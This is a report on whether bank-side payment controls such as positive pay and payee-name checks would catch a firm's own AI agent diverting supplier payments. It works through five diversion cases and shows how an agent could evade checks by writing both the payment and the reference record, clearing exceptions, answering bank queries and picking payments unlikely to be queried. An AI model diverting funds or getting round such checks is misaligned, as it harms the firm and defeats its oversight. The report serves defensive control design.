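# Bank-side payment controls as a check on a firm's own AI agents

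## How a firm's payment reaches its bank and what an AI agent can do along the way

Bank-side payment controls are checks a bank or payment network runs on its customers' payments, using systems the customers do not operate. A bank may compare incoming cheques with a list its customer supplied, check a payee's name against the name on the receiving account, cap the amount that can leave in a day, or score each payment for signs of fraud. Banks built most of these controls to stop forgers, thieves and con artists.

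An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works towards a goal by planning steps and operating other software. Some firms have begun to give agents part of the work of paying suppliers. An agent with that job may hold valid credentials, meaning keys, tokens or log-ins that the firm issued and the bank accepts. If it sends the firm's money somewhere the firm did not intend, no one has forged a payment instruction or broken into an account. This is called diversion, a long-standing problem with human bookkeepers, in which someone or something entitled to make a firm's payments uses its money for a purpose the firm did not intend.

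Whether a bank's controls would catch an AI agent that diverts a firm's payments depends first on what the bank can see, and the bank sees little of why the firm is paying anyone.

### One payment from start to finish

An imaginary British wholesaler makes 40 supplier payments every working day, or 880 in a month of 22 working days. They total £2 million a month, so the average payment is about £2,270. Where a control exists only in the United States or the euro area, we assume the firm makes the same payments from an account there. One of today's 40 payments is £2,300 for cardboard boxes.

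That payment starts with the supplier record, an entry in the firm's accounting system that holds the box maker's name, bank account number and payment terms. Somebody creates the entry at the first order and edits it when the supplier writes to say it has changed banks. Each later payment uses the account number in this entry, so if the number is wrong, every payment will go wrong until someone notices.

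The invoice arrives next, by email, through a web portal or as a data feed. Staff or software read it and match it against the purchase order for the boxes and the warehouse's note that they arrived. Agents already do much of this. Forrester, a research company, wrote in May 2026 that invoice capture now runs without human involvement at many organisations, and that agents can match invoices even when deliveries are partial or the order has several levels.

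The bill then needs approval, which may come from a manager or from a rule that a manager wrote. In a 2026 essay on corporate treasury (the department that manages a company's cash), J.P. Morgan describes agents that approve low-risk expenses and pass unusual cases to a person. It also notes that bank platforms enforce approvals on instructions from agents, so part of this step can happen at the bank.

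After approval, the firm instructs its bank. It can upload a payment file, which for the wholesaler would be a list of 40 lines, each with a name, an account number, an amount and a reference. Or it can use an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send commands to another. Crisil Coalition Greenwich, which surveys corporate banking, reports that APIs allow firms to embed payments directly in their accounting and treasury systems. Once a firm has done that, its software can pay a supplier by issuing a command.

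The bank now authenticates the instruction, which means checking that it comes from a holder of valid credentials. *Agentic AI in the payments chain* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, explains that the British and European rule for electronic payments requires the payer to provide at least two independent elements from knowledge (such as a PIN), possession (such as a phone) and inherence (such as a fingerprint). The rule is designed for human payers. An agent has no fingerprint, so the practical solution is a token, limited in time and scope, which attests that a person passed the check earlier.

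The bank then runs its own checks on the balance, limits, sanctions lists and signs of fraud, and releases the money onto a payment rail, a system that carries payments between banks. In Britain this is often Faster Payments, which has moved money almost instantly since 2008. Other rails include ACH (the Automated Clearing House) in the United States, the SEPA schemes in the euro area, and card networks. The receiving bank credits the account whose number was in the instruction.

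| Step | Can an agent do it? | What the paying bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier record | Yes, if the firm lets it edit the record | Nothing |
| Invoice and matching | Yes, and many already do | Nothing |
| Approval | Yes, within limits the firm sets | Nothing, unless the approval happens on the bank's platform |
| Payment file or API call | Yes | Payee name, account number, amount, date, reference |
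| Authentication | Yes, with keys or tokens from the firm | Which credential came with the instruction |
| Bank checks | No | The instruction and the history of the account |
| Rail | No | Whether the payment went through |
| Receiving account | No | The account number; the receiving bank knows the holder |

The bank usually first sees a payment halfway down the table. By then, the firm has answered the questions that decide whether the payment is proper (did it order boxes, did they arrive, and does the account really belong to the box maker), and an agent may have supplied all the answers. The bank receives only a name, two numbers, a date and a line of text.

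A payment platform that sits between the firm and its bank can check invoices, which the bank never receives. BILL, an American company that pays invoices for nearly 500,000 businesses, now compares each invoice with the supplier's billing history before it schedules a payment, according to The Paypers' *BILL launches agentic AI tools for SMB finance teams*.

### Push and pull

The £2,300 transfer is a push payment, meaning the payer's bank sends the money on the payer's instruction. In a pull payment, the payee's side asks for the money and the payer's bank releases it under a permission the payer gave beforehand. Direct debits and most card purchases are pull payments. A cheque is similar, since the payee's bank presents it and the payer's bank then decides whether to honour it.

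The rail alone does not determine whether a payment is a push or a pull. In *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, Klungness, Rosenthal and colleagues describe cryptocurrency transfers as a push system and contrast them with ACH and credit cards, but ACH carries both kinds of payment. An American firm pushes money when it pays wages by ACH, and its electricity company can use ACH to pull the monthly bill from the firm's account.

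This matters for control because a pull reaches the bank as a demand from outside the firm, so the bank can ask the firm whether it expected the payment. With a push, the bank first learns of the payment from the firm's own instruction. If an agent wrote that instruction, the bank has to assess it using the agent's data and whatever it knows from the account's history and from other banks.

### Authentic and still unwanted

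Suppose the wholesaler's agent pays the box maker on Monday, then confuses the invoice number and pays the same bill again on Thursday. The bank checks Thursday's instruction and finds that the key is valid, the token is in date, nobody has altered the message in transit, the payee's name matches the account number, and the firm's account has the funds. Authentication has worked correctly, but the firm has paid £2,300 that it did not owe. A wholesaler might well buy boxes twice in a week, so the bank cannot tell from the instruction that the payment is a duplicate.

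Authentication establishes who sent the instruction. Authorisation is the firm's consent to the payment, as defined by law or the bank contract. Whether an agent's instruction counts as consent is unclear enough that the UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) asks if the rules need updating. Neither authentication nor authorisation establishes that the firm wanted the payment. A firm that tells its agent only to keep the warehouse supplied may have formally consented to purchases its directors would strongly object to.

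Much of the writing on safe agent payments concerns the first of these questions, including how to register an agent, how to give it a token of its own, and how a website can tell it from a malicious bot. These problems need solving, but even with a perfect solution the bank would learn only that the instruction came from the wholesaler's agent, which would also be true if the agent were diverting the payment.

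### Theft, deception and diversion

Money can go astray through an agent in three ways, and the differences decide what a bank could notice.

An outsider may steal the credentials and pose as the agent. Freshfields lists this among the new threats as identity spoofing. Credential theft is older than AI agents, and authentication exists to stop it. The thief's location, machine or time of connection may also look unusual.

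An outsider may instead deceive the agent without taking the credentials. J.P. Morgan expects attackers to target what agents read by fabricating invoices, corrupting records and altering payee details. Freshfields adds deceptive prompts, which trick an agent into misusing its tools, and false entries in its memory. The bank then receives an authentic instruction, and the agent has, in a sense, done its job, but with bad information. The nearest human equivalent is authorised push payment (APP) fraud, in which a fraudster deceives a payer into sending a push payment. The attacker still needs an account to receive the money, and other victims may already have reported that account.

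The agent may also divert the money itself, without any outsider's involvement. It might be pursuing an aim its makers never intended, or it might have stretched a legitimate instruction well past what anyone at the firm would accept. The reason makes little difference to the bank, because in both cases the credentials are correct, the connection comes from the usual place, and the receiving account need not belong to a known criminal. This report judges the controls against this situation, which is the one least covered in the sources on agent payments. Freshfields comes closest when it asks who bears the loss if an agent exceeds its customer's spending limit. J.P. Morgan asks who is accountable when an agent moves $340 million at three in the morning and something goes wrong. Both questions are about blame after the event, and neither covers what the bank would have seen.

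The boundary between deception and diversion is not always clear. If an agent reads a poisoned document in March and misdirects payments until August, an outsider was involved at the start, but by summer the bank would struggle to tell this from a case with no outsider. The distinction still matters because a control that works by spotting the fraudster, or the fraudster's account, can't work when there is no fraudster.

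### What authority agents have in 2026

The UK government describes AI that can analyse, initiate, approve and execute payments for consumers and firms, which covers nearly all of the firm's side of the chain. In practice, firms appear much more cautious about what they let agents do.

Crisil Coalition Greenwich (2026) found in February that roughly half of the large global companies in its study used some form of AI in their treasury departments, often for fairly basic automation. Fewer than one in ten had worked it into daily tasks such as forecasting and fraud detection. Treasurers most valued its use in reconciliation, which means checking the firm's books against its bank statements after the money has moved. In June, Zack Anderson, chief data and analytics officer of J.P. Morgan's payments business, spoke about what companies will hand over to a machine and at what thresholds. J.P.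 Morgan summed up his view of treasury as "next, but not yet", and he identified authorising high-value payments as the clearest test of delegation.

Agents have got further in accounts payable, the office that handles a firm's bills. The uses that Forrester singles out as delivering value there today are invoice capture, matching and the handling of awkward invoices, but not payment. In a separate survey that Forrester ran for the payments company Airwallex in early 2026, 1,279 people with a say in their organisation's finances reported that, on average, 11% of core finance workflows ran with minimal human input. That figure covers all finance work, so the share for payments is probably lower.

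The most concrete case is a pilot that Visa announced on 20 October 2026 with BILL and Billtrust, a company that runs payment portals for suppliers. Billtrust uses a Visa protocol to recognise BILL's agent and admit it to the supplier's portal without a separate log-in. The agent then pays the invoice by card, using a token instead of the card details. Smith reported in *Visa teams up with billing firms to enable AI-driven invoice payments* that no human authentication takes place. A person still approves the payment, however, since Visa states that the agent makes no payment decisions and only executes what the buyer has already approved, along a path tied to one specific invoice.

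Some vendors offer agents that can pay without a human approving every step. Ramp (2026), which sells spending software to businesses, describes agents that do this within a set of approved suppliers, spending limits and payment methods. Meow, a business banking platform, lets a customer use each agent's API key to give it read-only access, the power to request spending, or full autonomy. The payments available to agents include domestic ACH and wire transfers. These descriptions come from sales pages, which show that a firm can buy an agent with the power to pay but not how many firms have done so.

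Demand seems to drop at the same point. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* cites a survey of 2,474 small and mid-size businesses in which 31% wanted their bank's AI to keep track of bills and 21% wanted it to pay them. One in five is still a lot of firms, though, and the February survey of treasuries is old by the standards of this technology. My cautious reading is that an agent with full power to pay is unusual in 2026, but any firm that wants one can have it.

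### Five diversions

This report assumes that the wholesaler has such an agent. It maintains the supplier records, matches invoices, approves ordinary bills and sends the instructions to the bank, and nobody at the firm checks each payment individually. The report tests every control against five cases of diversion. A real diversion could combine several of them, but keeping them separate makes it easier to tell which feature of a payment a control reacts to.

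1. In the changed-account case, the agent replaces a real supplier's account number with that of an account held in another name. The box maker's name, the £2,300 and the invoice reference all stay as they were. The box maker itself gets nothing.

2. In the invented-supplier case, the agent adds a false supplier to the firm's records, and the name it enters is the true name on the receiving account. Name and number therefore agree. The firm has never bought anything from this supplier.

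3. In the genuine-seller case, the agent buys something real from a real seller for a purpose of its own. It might rent computing time from a well-known cloud company. The seller delivers what it sold and has no idea that anything is amiss.

4. In the small-sums case, the agent diverts amounts that are each ordinary for the firm, over a long period. One extra payment of average size every month would make 881 payments where there had been 880. After a year the firm would be short of about £27,000.

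5. In the other-rail case, the money leaves by a route that the control in question does not cover, such as a card or a digital wallet. Which route that is changes with the control: for a check on cheques, an ordinary bank transfer is already another rail.

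## What makes a check independent of the agent

A check run by the bank can still depend on the wholesaler's agent, even though the agent cannot reach the bank's computers. The check needs data to compare the payment with, someone to decide what happens when the two disagree, and settings that determine which payments it covers. The firm often provides all three, and a firm that has handed its payments to an agent may have handed these over as well.

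### Four questions

How far a control is independent of the agent depends on the answers to four questions:

1. Who supplies the reference record, meaning the data against which the control compares a payment?
2. Who runs the comparison?
3. Who decides on exceptions, the payments that fail the comparison and wait for a decision?
4. Who can change the settings, such as the size of a limit or the address that receives alerts?

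A control is fully independent of the agent if the agent has no power over any part of it. This depends on what the agent could do with the access it has, whatever the firm's organisation chart shows. For example, if the finance director is supposed to clear exceptions but has given the agent her log-in, the control is not fully independent, because the agent can clear them too.

| What the agent controls | What can happen to a diverted payment |
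|---|---|
| Reference record | It matches, because the agent wrote both sides |
| Comparison | The agent reports a match without making one |
| Exceptions | The control stops the payment and the agent releases it |
| Settings | The control never examines the payment |

Running the control at the bank makes only the comparison independent of the agent. Positive pay, for example, is a bank service that compares cheques or debits presented for payment with a list the firm supplied. If the wholesaler's agent uploads that list, clears the exceptions on the bank's website and holds the administrator's rights, the control fails on the other three questions, even if the bank runs the comparison perfectly. Confirmation of Payee (CoP), the UK service that compares the payee name the payer enters with the name on the receiving account, does better on the reference record because the receiving bank supplies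 it.

Exceptions and settings are fairly easy to fix, since the firm can reserve both for a person whose log-in the agent does not hold. The reference record is harder to fix because the firm usually knows better than anyone else whom it owes and how much. A record from outside the firm will therefore often be more independent but less informative, a trade-off auditors have worked with for decades.

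### What auditors ask of outside evidence

An auditor gives an opinion on accounts that the firm's own staff prepared, mostly from records they wrote themselves. The source of evidence therefore matters in ISA 500, the international standard on audit evidence. The British version, the FRC's *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 500* (2025), states that evidence is generally more reliable if it comes from independent sources outside the firm. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, which governs audits of American listed companies, contains much the same rule. Both standards attach conditions, most of which also apply to banks.

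A source of outside evidence has to know the subject. The FRC text gives an uninformed source as an example of when outside evidence may be unreliable, and the PCAOB's rule requires the source to be knowledgeable as well as independent. A bank knows who holds an account with it, but it doesn't know whether the goods being paid for arrived. Its independence therefore makes a check on the account holder's name much more reliable, but adds almost nothing to a check on whether the firm owed the money.

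Independence also depends on how information reaches the person checking it. When an auditor receives outside information in electronic form from the company under audit, the American standard requires the auditor to find out how the company handled it, and to test either whether the company changed it or the company's controls over it. This rule applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The wholesaler has much the same problem. The box maker's letter saying that it has changed banks is outside evidence, but once the agent has typed the new account number into the supplier record, anyone who relies on that record is relying on the agent's copy.

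A separate standard, ISA 505, covers confirmations, in which an auditor asks a third party, such as a customer or a bank, whether a figure is right. The FRC's *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (UK) 505 (Revised)* (2023) requires the auditor to keep control of the request by choosing whom to ask, addressing the request properly and having the reply sent directly back. Even then, the third party may agree without checking. The auditor can leave the amount blank so that the respondent has to look it up, but fewer people then reply. If a bank asks the wholesaler "Did you mean to pay £2,300?", the wholesaler may likewise say yes without checking.

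When the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) proposed a stricter ISA 505 in 2007, it said in *Proposed International Standard on Auditing (ISA) 505 (Revised and Redrafted)* that external confirmations had not always been as reliable as expected. The board now also wants to tighten ISA 500, its standard on audit evidence. According to the Australian AUASB's summary, *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), auditors would have to evaluate the reliability of information, whereas today they only have to consider it. Relevant attributes would include accuracy, authenticity and absence of bias. The IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final text for the end of 2027.

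The comparison with banks is limited because auditors usually work after the money has gone, look for errors large enough to distort the accounts, and can wait for a reply. Auditing standards help explain when to trust outside evidence, but they don't show that banks catch diversions.

### Separation of duty

In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987), David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney argued that military systems mainly protect secrets, whereas businesses mainly need integrity, meaning records that nobody can falsify. They described two rules for protecting it. Staff may change data only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, and no single person may carry out every part of a transaction, which is called separation of duty. Specialists held a workshop on the paper that October, recorded in NIST's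 *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

In Clark and Wilson's example of a purchase, one person authorises the order, another records the arrival of the goods, and others record the invoice and authorise the payment. A computer can't check whether the goods are in the warehouse, but if different people made the entries and the entries agree, either the goods arrived or several people lied together. The wholesaler has given a single agent the invoice, the approval and the payment, so agreement among those entries is much weaker evidence than it used to be.

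Clark and Wilson's basic rule for separation of duty was that anyone who may create or certify a procedure may not run it, which is why the list above includes the question about settings. Separation of duty also requires that the participants not collude. Clark and Wilson suggested choosing at random who performs each step, so that conspirators could not count on working together.

Clark and Wilson's full set of rules may be stricter than a sound control needs. Nash and Poland, two security consultants, found that a widely used product for protecting financial transactions enforced a sensible policy with separation of duty but did not satisfy those rules. They also described a commercial policy of dynamic separation, in which the steps a person may take depend on what that person has already done. For instance, a clerk might prepare one payment and approve another, but never do both for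 the same payment. For the wholesaler, this means somebody has to check who did what on each payment, because giving two agents different job titles is not enough.

### Why two checks may be worth little more than one

The usual reason to add a bank's check to the firm's own is that few diversions should get past both. Suppose each check misses 10% of diversions. If their failures are independent, the second check misses 10% of the diversions that got past the first, so together they miss 1%. If a miss by one check makes a miss by the other more likely, together they miss more than 1%.

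Now suppose that a shared cause defeats both checks in 5% of cases. Out of 1,000 diversions, both checks miss those 50. Each check still misses 100 in total, so it must miss another 50 of the remaining 950, which is about 5.26%. If these remaining misses are independent, both checks miss 5.26% of 5.26% of the 950, or between two and three diversions. The combined miss rate is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0526² ≈ 0.053

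Each check is as good as it was before, but the pair now misses about 5.3% of diversions instead of 1%.

Engineers call this common-cause failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws lessons from the Large Hadron Collider, separates the shared cause from the remaining independent failures in the same way. It concludes that even a fairly small shared cause can dominate when independent failures are rare. In the example, the shared cause accounts for 50 of the roughly 53 diversions that both checks miss.

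The 5% is an illustration and may seem too pessimistic, since it means that half of each check's misses come from the shared cause. Engineers call this share the beta factor, and *Per-State Signatures and Mean Time-to-Failure* (2026) gives a typical range of 1% to 10% for well-designed redundant equipment. At 10%, our two checks would together miss about 1.8% of diversions, still a big improvement on one check. But according to the same paper, the share rises when components have the same environment, design or maintenance. Engineers work hard to keep redundant parts separate, whereas a firm may let one agent write both the payment and the reference record. For a false account number that appears in both, the beta factor could be close to 100%, and the second check would add almost nothing.

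Other shared causes are more ordinary. A forged letter might put false details in the supplier record and also provide the telephone number a clerk calls to confirm them. One login might give access to both the payment screen and the control's settings. The same tired employee might clear the exceptions from two systems. Two checks might both compare names, so neither can detect a payment to a correctly named seller for something the firm never wanted.

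AI reviewers add another shared cause of error, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when a model judging another model's answers shared a wrong answer with it, the judge marked that answer as right. The judge therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten AI judges, which left the ten with about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. Using a different type of model may not solve the problem, since *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors across two kinds of AI judge. None of these judges reviewed payments, so the numbers do not transfer directly. Still, a firm that has a second agent approve the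 first agent's payments cannot count on the separation that Clark and Wilson wanted from two people.

Adding checks does not help much if they share a weakness. If the shared cause also defeats a third check, the three together still miss about 5.0% of diversions, while three independent checks would miss 0.1%. The PCAOB has a similar rule for auditors, who cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type.

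All these calculations assume that diverted payments are chosen at random. An agent that knows which payments the bank usually queries may divert payments the bank is less likely to query, so miss rates measured on past frauds could be too low.

### The argument for relying on a bank

The four questions cover who controls a check. A check that the agent does not control can still be useless if it never sees the payment, looks at the wrong information or works too slowly. The case for relying on a bank to catch a diversion therefore needs five premises:

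1. The payment passes through the bank.
2. The bank holds information the agent cannot alter.
3. That information differs between a diversion and an ordinary payment.
4. The bank acts before the money is beyond recall.
5. The agent cannot answer the bank's query itself.

If all five premises hold, the bank has a real chance of stopping the diversion, though its staff can still overlook a warning and the firm's staff can still approve a payment by mistake. If any premise is false, whether the bank stops the money depends mostly on luck.

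In the other-rail case, the agent might bypass the wholesaler's bank by paying with a card from another issuer or from a digital wallet that already holds money. The bank would then see at most a monthly card bill or an earlier transfer into the wallet, not the purchase itself.

The agent can alter the bank's information if it supplies the reference record or can edit it. The bank's own payment history is safer because the agent cannot rewrite past transactions, but each new payment it makes adds to that history. After the agent has run the wholesaler's payments for six months, the bank's standard for a normal payment is based largely on the agent's own activity.

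Information can also be safe from the agent and still fail to distinguish a diversion from a legitimate payment. In the genuine-seller case, the two may differ only in why the agent made the purchase, which the bank cannot see. In the small-sums case, the one extra payment raises the wholesaler's monthly total by only about 0.1%, and a bank that queried every change of that size would constantly be querying ordinary business.

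A check can be fully independent and still act too late. With Faster Payments, an alert the next morning may arrive after the recipient has spent the money. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* makes the same point about protection barriers. The bank may still be able to recover the money if it is in the receiving account and the receiving bank is willing to hold it.

Finally, the agent may answer the bank's query, either directly, if the query goes to an inbox, website or API that it operates, or through an honest person. Suppose the bank rings the finance director about a £2,300 payment to the box maker. She finds a matching invoice and supplier record in the accounting system and tells the bank to go ahead. If the agent maintains both records, she has only repeated the agent's answer. To confirm the payment independently, she would have to ask the box maker, using contact details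 that did not come from the agent.

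## Positive pay: checking payments against the firm's own list

The list a bank uses for positive pay usually comes from the same accounting system that produced the firm's cheques. American banks sell positive pay to businesses, so suppose the wholesaler pays some suppliers by cheque from a dollar account in the United States.

### From issue file to decision

Citi's *What is Check Positive Pay?* divides the procedure into four steps:

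1. The firm sends the bank an issue file, which is a list of the cheques it has written. Each row has at least a cheque number and an amount, and often a date and a payee.
2. A payee deposits a cheque. When it reaches the firm's bank for payment, the bank looks for it in the file.
3. If the details match, the bank pays. If they don't, the cheque becomes an exception and the bank notifies the firm.
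4. Someone at the firm with the right log-in looks at the exception and tells the bank to pay the cheque or return it.

The fourth step has a deadline, and the firm's contract with the bank determines what happens if nobody answers in time. Fredrikson, an American law firm that advises banks on these contracts, describes three common defaults. The bank may pay every unanswered exception, return every one, or pay those below a certain amount and return the rest. A firm that chose the first default and never read its exceptions would pay for positive pay and get almost no protection from it.

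Setting up the service is usually easy because most companies already have the necessary data in their accounts payable systems, according to Regions Bank's *Positive Pay*. At the wholesaler, the agent runs the system that holds this data.

### Standard, payee, reverse and ACH positive pay

Standard positive pay checks each cheque's number and amount, and at some banks its date, against the firm's issue file. It does not check the payee's name, even if the file includes it. OrboGraph's *Reliance on Traditional Positive Pay Puts Corporate Clients at Major Risk*, a post from a software vendor, retells the case of a school district that had sent its bank a complete issue file. A thief intercepted one of the district's mailed cheques and changed the payee, and the bank paid it because the number, date and amount still matched the file.

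Payee positive pay also compares the payee's name, which software reads from an image of the cheque. Some banks charge extra for this and others don't offer it.

In reverse positive pay, the firm makes the comparison. Each morning the bank sends it a list of the cheques that have arrived for payment, and the firm tells the bank which ones to pay. Federal Reserve Financial Services, the part of the US central bank that processes payments, supplies a report that banks can use for this, with images of both sides of each cheque. Reverse positive pay suits firms that have trouble producing an issue file.

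ACH positive pay covers electronic debits instead of cheques. The firm tells its bank which companies may debit its account, and the bank rejects other debits or holds them as exceptions. Marks reports in *Check fraud is rising. Here’s how businesses can protect themselves* that a bank without such a list has to post every debit, because the bank that sent the debit vouches for it. The list does not restrict transfers the firm sends, which need a separate list of permitted payees.

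The Reserve Bank of India's *Positive Pay System for Cheque Truncation System* (2020) required banks to offer positive pay from January 2021 to any account holder writing a cheque for ₹50,000 or more. The customer sends the date, payee and amount by text message, app, online banking or cash machine. The national clearing system compares these details with the cheque and reports any discrepancy to both the paying bank and the bank that presented the cheque. Customers may opt out, although a bank can make the scheme mandatory for cheques of ₹500,000 or more. Only cheques that comply with the scheme qualify for the clearing system's dispute procedure.

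The thresholds had not changed by January 2026, according to the Reserve Bank of India's *FAQs on Cheque Clearing* (2026). If the paying bank does not confirm a cheque by its deadline, the Indian clearing house treats the cheque as approved.

### A four-row issue file

Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends the bank an issue file listing four cheques. Three pay real bills, but outsiders later tamper with those cheques. The fourth is payable to a supplier that the agent made up.

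| Row in the issue file | Cheque the bank receives | Standard | Payee | Reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No. 1041, $2,300, box maker | No. 1041, **$23,000**, box maker | Exception | Exception | Stopped if the firm notices the amount |
| No. 1042, $1,850, haulier | No. 1042, $1,850, **a stranger** | Paid | Exception | Stopped if the firm notices the name |
| No. 1043, $2,410, pallet maker | **No. 1093**, $2,410, **a stranger** | Exception | Exception | Stopped if the firm notices the number |
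| No. 1044, $2,270, invented supplier | The same | Paid | Paid | Paid if the firm relies on the agent's records |

ACH positive pay would examine none of these, since all four are cheques.

Flagging a cheque as an exception doesn't always stop a fraudulent payment. Suppose nobody at the wholesaler answers, and the contract requires the bank to pay unanswered exceptions under $5,000 and return the rest. The bank then returns the altered cheque for $23,000 but pays the counterfeit for $2,410.

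Positive pay does not flag cheque 1044 as an exception. The agent wrote both the cheque and its row in the firm's list, so the number, amount and name match exactly. Better software for reading names would only confirm the match more reliably.

Dishonest employees have done much the same. In the Journal of Accountancy, a fraudster recounts how he registered a consulting business and opened a bank account in its name. He then requested a $27,000 cheque from his employer under one log-in and approved it under another. An issue file drawn from the employer's payment system would have listed that cheque along with the others.

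### What the fraud figures count

Surveys of cheque fraud mostly measure what happens in the first three rows. The Association for Financial Professionals' *2026 AFP Payments Fraud and Control Survey Report* (2026) draws on answers from 465 corporate treasury staff in the United States about their organisations' experience in 2025. Attempted or actual fraud involving cheques affected 58% of organisations, compared with 30% for ACH debits and 25% for wire transfers. The cheque figure was 63% the previous year, according to Marks.

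For its *2026 Risk Officer Report* (2026), Federal Reserve Financial Services surveyed 403 banks and credit unions in the last quarter of 2025. In the past 12 months, 63% said they or their account holders had faced attempted cheque fraud, and 31% reported losses from it, with a margin of error of six percentage points. Counterfeiting was increasing at 32% of institutions, cheque washing (altering a cheque with chemicals) at 21%, and alteration of the payee's name at 18%.

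Both surveys count organisations rather than cheques, so they don't show how likely a cheque is to be fraudulent or what share of frauds positive pay stops.

They are also almost entirely about outsiders. Among the organisations in the Association for Financial Professionals survey that had experienced fraud, 70% named fraudulent email as a source and 51% named outsiders using other methods, such as forged cheques. Only 3% named someone inside the organisation. When Federal Reserve Financial Services asked institutions to rank five types of payment fraud by frequency, the type that includes embezzlement came last, at 4%. Insider fraud may be that rare, but a firm also can't report a diversion that it has recorded as an ordinary bill.

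Figures on the use of positive pay are weaker. Respondents to the Federal Reserve survey listed it as a remedy for cheque fraud, but the survey did not measure how many firms have it. Marks cites unnamed industry reports that put use at about 35% of eligible business customers, and a study by a fraud-prevention company in which 77% of users reported fewer attempts or losses. I would not put much weight on the 77% figure, because some users might have seen a fall anyway. In the Association for Financial Professionals surveys, the share of organisations affected by cheque fraud has drifted down over ten years, probably because firms write fewer cheques. Banks report a different trend, and Federal Reserve Financial Services describes a resurgence of cheque fraud lasting several years.

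### Positive pay when the agent runs it

The four questions about independence give a poor result for a firm that leaves positive pay to its agent.

The agent supplies the issue file. If it can also edit the list of companies allowed to make ACH debits, it controls both of the records the bank checks payments against.

The bank runs the comparison in the standard, payee and ACH versions, and in India the clearing system does. In reverse positive pay the firm runs it, so if an agent handles the morning review, the agent controls both the record and the comparison, which makes this the least independent version. If a person does the review, it could be one of the better versions, because she would look at every cheque, not only those that failed to match.

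The bank sends exceptions back to the firm, so the agent can answer them if its log-in allows it. The Indian system is somewhat better here because it sends discrepancies to the two banks, although the paying bank may then ask its customer.

The contract sets the default for unanswered exceptions, the choice between standard and payee comparison, and the accounts that the service covers, so it matters who at the firm can ask the bank to change these settings. Fredrikson recommends that the contract also limit the bank's liability for following the customer's instructions, and American law tends to leave an employer with losses from payees its own staff supplied. The wholesaler would probably have to bear the loss on cheque 1044.

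### Taking the list away from the agent

The firm can fix much of this without new technology at the bank by giving the list and the exceptions to a person or system that the agent cannot reach. The Federal Reserve's *Preventing Check Fraud* similarly advises firms with human staff to have a second person approve each cheque, and to have different people issue cheques and reconcile the accounts.

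At the wholesaler, the purchasing manager could compile the list from the orders she placed and the warehouse's delivery notes. She would upload it with credentials the agent does not hold and receive the exceptions on her own phone. The bank would accept changes to the settings only from her and the finance director together. If the agent wrote cheque 1044, the bank would not find it on her list and would send her an exception. She would ask her colleagues about the supplier, and none of them would recognise it.

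This restores the separation of duty that Clark and Wilson described. The bank now compares the agent's cheque with a list from someone with her own reasons to believe the firm owes the money, instead of with the agent's own list, so a match is evidence that the payment is proper.

She has to have those reasons, though. If she just downloads the agent's cheque register every evening and forwards it to the bank, the bank is still checking payments against the agent's own list. A separate computer system has the same problem if it takes its data from supplier records that the agent can edit. Two log-ins don't guarantee that two people are involved either, since one man used both in the *Journal of Accountancy* case.

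The arrangement also takes work. If a quarter of the wholesaler's 880 monthly payments are cheques, she has to list 220 a month, or ten every working day. That is manageable, but the firm bought the agent to avoid this kind of work, so she may be tempted to let it draft the list.

### The five cases

Positive pay misses the changed-account case even with a separate list, because neither the cheque nor the issue file normally includes the payee's account number for the bank to compare. If the agent also made the cheque out to the holder of the other account, payee positive pay with a separate list would catch the new name, but standard positive pay would not.

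Cheque 1044 is made out to an invented supplier. Every version of positive pay misses it if the agent supplies the list. A separate list catches it if whoever compiles that list checks that the firm bought something from the supplier.

When the seller is genuine, the agent's own list again matches the payment. If someone else compiles the list, the result depends on how well that person knows the firm's needs. The purchasing manager would question a cheque to a cloud company the wholesaler had never used, but she might accept a larger bill from one it already used. If the seller collects by ACH debit, a separate list of permitted companies stops a new seller but lets an existing one through.

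A separate list works best in the small-sums case. The bank looks for an exact match, so it treats any unlisted cheque as an exception, whether it is for $20 or $20,000, and the one extra payment a month is no harder to find because it looks ordinary. But if the bank pays small exceptions by default when nobody responds, the cheque will go through while the manager is on holiday. And if the agent pads a real bill instead of writing an extra cheque, the manager will catch it only if she took the correct amount from the order. If the list comes from the agent itself, positive pay catches none of these payments.

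No version of positive pay helps in the other-rail case, because an agent that can make transfers doesn't need to write a cheque. In the Association for Financial Professionals survey, 87% of organisations use cheques, but 72% of those use them for a quarter of their payments or less. If the wholesaler makes exactly a quarter of its payments by cheque, the other 660 each month are not checked against the issue file. ACH positive pay would cover any of those that suppliers collect as ACH debits, but not the transfers the firm sends.

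## Payee name verification: checking the name against the receiving bank's records

Positive pay does not check the transfers a firm sends, and from here on we assume that all 880 of the wholesaler's monthly payments are transfers. Banks in Britain and the euro area check transfers by asking the receiving bank whether the payee's name matches the account. The British service is called Confirmation of Payee (CoP). The euro area's, Verification of Payee (VoP), has been compulsory for banks since 9 October 2025.

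The wholesaler's agent cannot edit the receiving bank's records. However, the firm still decides how to act on the result of the check, and in the euro area it can often opt out of the check.

### From a name to an answer

Suppose the box maker is a company called Bexford Boxes Ltd. The Euro Banking Association's *A match made in heaven?*, a guide by payment specialists from 20 institutions, divides a VoP check into steps that come to this:

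1. The wholesaler gives its bank the payee's name and IBAN (international bank account number).
2. The bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. It must do this straight away, before it lets the wholesaler authorise the payment.
3. The receiving bank finds the account and compares the name with its own records.
4. The receiving bank returns one of four answers, which the wholesaler's bank passes on.
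5. The wholesaler authorises the payment, corrects it or cancels it.

| Answer | What the payer learns |
|---|---|
| Match | The name fits the account |
| Close match | The name nearly fits, and the payer sees the name on the bank's records |
| No match | The name does not fit, and the money may go to someone other than the intended payee |
| Not possible | Nobody could make the comparison, so the same warning applies |

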